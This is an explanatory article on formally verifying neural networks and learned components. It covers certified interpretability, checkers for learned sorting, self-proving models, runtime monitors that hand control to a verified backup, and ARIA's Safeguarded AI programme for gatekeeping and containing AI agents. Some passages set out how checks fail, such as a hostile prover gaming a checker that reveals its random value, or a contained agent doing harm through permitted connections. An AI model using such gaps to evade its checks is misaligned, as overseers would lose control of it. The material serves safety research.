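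Their main difficulty was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches trained weights exactly, and the remaining differences follow no pattern. A proof has to assume that these differences combine in the worst possible way, so the bound weakens at each stage of the calculation. The sorting network with weights of 0.99 has the same problem on a small scale: its guaranteed error grows from 0.01 to 0.1 over ten layers. The transformers in the study had a single layer and lacked several standard components, and the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

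*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It takes a finding about the model's attention on one input and proves that the finding also holds for nearby inputs. For the first layer, this takes about a second per sample. The proofs reach the second of GPT-2's twelve layers, and the tests for each layer used only five samples. The proofs establish where the model directs its attention, but they don't show that its final answer is right.

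### Turning weights back into code

Another option is to extract a readable program from the network and verify that program instead. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents MIPS, a fully automatic method that turns simple algorithms learned by a network into Python code. Hoare's rules apply again once the algorithm is program text.

A proof about the extracted program may not hold for the network, because the extraction may have missed something. Proving that the two agree on every input would be another network-verification problem, with the difficulties described above. For a task such as sorting, that proof is unnecessary, because the user can run the verified program instead of the network. This doesn't help with recognising pedestrians, where, as far as anyone knows, there is no short program to extract.

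In 2026, researchers began to test whether general-purpose language models can read weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a model a network's weights as text without letting it run the network, and compares this task to reading a program. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the experiments with Claude, which has no special training for the task. In some of the experiments, the model also produces or changes weights, and is allowed only 5 to 50 batches of test runs and no automated search.

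A model may misread a network, but a verifier can sometimes check its reading, just as Dafny checks an invariant that a model has proposed. Suppose a model describes the network with the weight of 0.99 as returning the larger of two numbers. A verifier would reject this description and could return (1, 0) as a counterexample. If the model then proposed the weaker claim that the output is within 0.01 of the larger number for inputs between 0 and 1, the verifier could prove it by considering two cases.

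## Guarantees for learned components that are not themselves proved

A program that contains an unverified network can still be provably correct if ordinary code around the network makes up for its mistakes. Sorting is again a good example.

### A sort that begins with a guess

In *The Case for a Learned Sorting Algorithm* (2020), Kristo, Vaidya and colleagues trained a small model to estimate what share of a list is smaller than a given number. If 30 percent of a million items are smaller than x, then x belongs near position 300,000. The program moves each item to its predicted position, and an insertion sort then puts any items still out of order in their correct places.

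The table shows how much work is left for the insertion sort on the list [33,47,12,5,28], assuming that items with the same predicted position stay in their original order.

| The model's predictions | List before the repair | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | [5,12,28,33,47] | 0 |
| 33 one place too early | [5,12,33,28,47] | 1 |
| 47 in first place | [47,5,12,28,33] | 4 |
| Everything in reverse | [47,33,28,12,5] | 10 |

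Every row ends with the same sorted list. Insertion sort alone would need 7 swaps on the original list. The program is still faster than that after one bad prediction, but a terrible model makes it slower.

The proof of insertion sort assumed nothing about the array's initial order, so it applies whatever the model predicts. But insertion sort can't restore a lost item. If the program wrote each item directly into its predicted slot, 47 and 5 in the third row would both go to position 0, and the 5 would overwrite the 47. Kristo and colleagues prevent this by counting how many items share each predicted position before placing any of them, which leaves room for all. One must therefore also prove that the placement step keeps every item and stays inside the array. This proof is about ordinary code and can treat the model as an arbitrary function.

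The learned sort was on average 3.38 times as fast as C++'s standard sort on up to a billion numbers from a normal distribution. Repeated items slow it down, because the model makes the same prediction for equal items, so they crowd together. Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska (2021) report in *Defeating duplicates* that their original program slowed down by 22 percent when 72 percent of the items were duplicates. They redesigned it to sort such lists faster, though the original had also sorted them correctly.

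If a model put a million different items in reverse order, insertion sort would need about 500 billion swaps to correct the order. *PCF Learned Sort* (2024) prevents this by using the model only to divide the items into buckets. If a bucket turns out too large, a standard sorting method takes over. The number of steps for n items is then at most on the order of n log n, however bad the predictions are.

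*LearnedSort as a learning-augmented SampleSort* (2023) places this work in the field of algorithms with predictions. These algorithms are meant to beat the usual method when their predictions are good and to be not much worse when they are bad. To search a sorted table, for example, the program starts at the predicted position and looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and more places away until it has passed the record, then runs a binary search on the last gap. In a table of a million records, this takes about 8 comparisons if the prediction is off by 10 places and about 40 at worst, compared with about 20 for plain binary search. Unlike the verified database index, this search needs no proven bound on the model's error.

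### Checking each answer

Few tasks have a repair step as convenient as insertion sort, but many have answers that are easier to check than to find. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed the program checker, which tests a program's answers one at a time. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f, and it returns P(x) on input x. The checker should accept P(x) if P is right on every input. If P(x) differs from f(x), the checker should reject it with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs. The checker may also run P on other inputs.

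To check a sorted list, one has to compare its items with those of the input. The obvious way is to sort both lists, which requires a sorting program one already trusts. A random number avoids this. Let a₁ to aₙ be the input and b₁ to bₙ the output, and let p be a prime larger than any of the items. The checker picks a random r below p and tests whether

```
(r − a₁)(r − a₂)…(r − aₙ) = (r − b₁)(r − b₂)…(r − bₙ)    modulo p
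```

If the lists contain the same items, the two sides are equal for every r. If not, they are different polynomials in r and agree for at most n − 1 values. For [1,1,2] and [1,2,2], the two sides differ by (r − 1)(r − 2), so the checker wrongly accepts only when r is 1 or 2. With a thousand items and p = 2^61 − 1, the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in a quadrillion. The checker has to pick r after the program's output is fixed, because a hostile program given r could search for a wrong list that passes.

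A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning evidence along with its answer. For example, a program sorting [3,1,2] could return [1,2,3] along with each item's zero-based position in the input, 1, 2, 0. The checker then confirms that every position appears exactly once, that each value matches the input at its position, and that the output is in order. The checker needs no random numbers and is short enough to verify in Dafny, even if a neural network does the sorting.

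A failed check still leaves the user without a correct answer. For sorting, a slower verified program can supply one:

```
b := learned_sort(a);
if b passes the check then return b
else return verified_sort(a)
```

If the check is exact and the learned sort always returns something, this program meets the full specification on every list. A time limit on the learned sort ensures the second condition. The network's failure rate then affects only the running time. Where no reliable fallback exists, the user can run the network again or do without an answer.

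### Models that supply their own evidence

Amit and colleagues trained models to give an answer and then convince a fixed checking algorithm that it is right. They call these Self-Proving models. Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, with two further whole numbers as evidence. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6 and the evidence is −1 and 1:

```
6 = (−1) × 12 + 1 × 18
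```

Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Since 6 divides both, it is the greatest. The wrong answer 3 also divides both, but no evidence for it exists, because every sum of multiples of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. The checker therefore never accepts a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and compared several ways of training it:

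| Training | Right answer | Right answer with valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted evidence | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for passing the check | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was right most often, but its users couldn't tell which 2 answers in 1,000 were wrong. With the last model, users could be certain of 960 answers in 1,000 but had to set aside the other 40, about 26 of which were also right. Nobody needs a network for this task, since Euclid's algorithm solves it quickly and never fails. Each new task also needed its own checker and trained model.

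Some facts have no known short proof, but a checker can still establish them by asking questions. Suppose a prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph (a set of points joined by lines) into another. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

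*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models can do this without special training. The benchmark has 100 cases, 40 with several rounds of questions and the rest with a single piece of evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average. On 8 of the multi-round cases, it found the right method but failed anyway, for instance by making mistakes in the exchange with the checker. Shu and colleagues kept only cases that this model could complete within ten minutes when shown the solution, so the benchmark excludes harder cases.

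Other researchers have replaced the fixed checker with a second model. This lets them check answers to questions that have no formal definition, but gives up soundness, the guarantee that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the accuracy of a language model judging another model's answers fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because the judge didn't know enough about the subjects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person as the checker and sets separate limits on how often that person accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The guarantee depends on how accurately those two rates are estimated.

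### What a clean test record guarantees

If nobody can check a program's answers automatically, people can judge a sample of them and estimate how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on a share p of inputs. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, this probability would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5 percent. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that a program fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a failure.

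If a test fails and the programmer fixes the bug, the calculation needs fresh tests. Passing the same tests again doesn't count, because the programmer wrote the new program with them in mind.

A failure rate estimated from tests is reliable only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a sorting routine fails on every list longer than 10,000 items, and each test list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that long. The routine has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it passes, the tester will report a failure rate below 0.3 percent, which is true for lists drawn from the test distribution. But the routine will fail every time for a customer whose lists are all longer than 10,000 items.

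If no input is more than k times as likely in new data as in the tests, the guarantee extends to the new data with a failure rate below k × 3/n. For the customer with long lists, k is 1,000 and the bound is 300 percent, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

If an adversary chooses the inputs, k has no useful limit. Someone who finds a single input that makes the program fail can send it every time, even if the testers would be very unlikely to draw it. The attacker can't influence the random number r in the sorting check, because the checker draws a new one for each answer. An attacker also can't make the learned sort return a wrong list, but could slow it down by sending lists whose items its model places badly.

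### Acting before the answer can be checked

A sorting program can hold back its result until the check is complete, but a program that drives a car has to act immediately and can't take an action back. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, mentions a design for such systems in which a runtime monitor can switch between a main controller and a backup. The proof covers the behaviour of the combination.

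Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 40 metres to stop from this speed. The monitor checks ten times a second. Before the next check, the learned controller could at worst accelerate by 3 metres per second every second. The car would then be about 2 metres closer, moving at 20.3 metres per second, and would need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup if the gap is less than about 43.2 metres.

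Every check preserves the invariant that the backup can still stop the car in time. The only thing the proof assumes about the learned controller is its maximum acceleration, but it also assumes that the brakes work as described. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 200 metres to stop.

### Gatekeepers for advanced AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a much more ambitious version in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. They want proofs to constrain even AI that is more capable than people, along with the machines it could use to do harm. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

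- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model

In the car example, the braking and acceleration figures are the world model, and "never hit the obstacle" is the specification. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution, but it can leave out the rest.

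Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not work for the threats people worry about most, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk.

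Biology is harder still. On Dickson's account, proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The measurements needed to start a simulation of the whole body don't exist either. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and collected 1.4 petabytes of data. Even a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser wouldn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the machine.

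A commenter on the essay replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one. The aim was to prove, for example, that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require predicting what every sequence would do to a body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, because comparing a sequence with a list is a software task that can be specified exactly. But the comparison gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

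Proponents also say that the past rarity of such proofs is a poor guide to the future, since AI will make mathematics much easier. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models of the physical world. Nearly all the large proofs of 2026 are about software, which fits that prediction. Tegmark's demonstration in the talk *Provably Safe AI* is also about software. Researchers extracted a learned addition algorithm from a network as Python code, then proved in Dafny that it adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark then argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as untested drugs are. Addition has an exact specification and doesn't depend on the physical world, so the example does little to show that such bounds are achievable.

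A model can be imprecise if it errs only on the safe side. An engineer who isn't sure about the brakes can assume they are weaker than they probably are, and the monitor will hand over control earlier. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but only where somebody knows a safe limit. Dickson's other example is a chatbot that must never misinform anyone, and nobody knows what a cautious model of a reader's mind would contain.

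The world model can also be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn models simple enough to analyse formally, and cites methods that measure how far such a model departs from the environment. But those measurements come from experience, so like any test results, they may no longer hold if conditions change. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. For example, a model of braking that is right on 999 days out of 1,000 could still be wrong on the one icy day.

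### What happened to the British programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

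In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than general chat access. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan was based on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress proved wrong.

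Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof and on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Ammann's list of open problems includes how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system in front of them, which was one of Dickson's points.

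ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Even so, the programme has moved to the area where Dickson agrees that proofs work. One use it now names is containing AI agents. A proof could show that the software around an agent never lets it open a forbidden file or network connection, but the agent could still do harm through the connections it is allowed to use.
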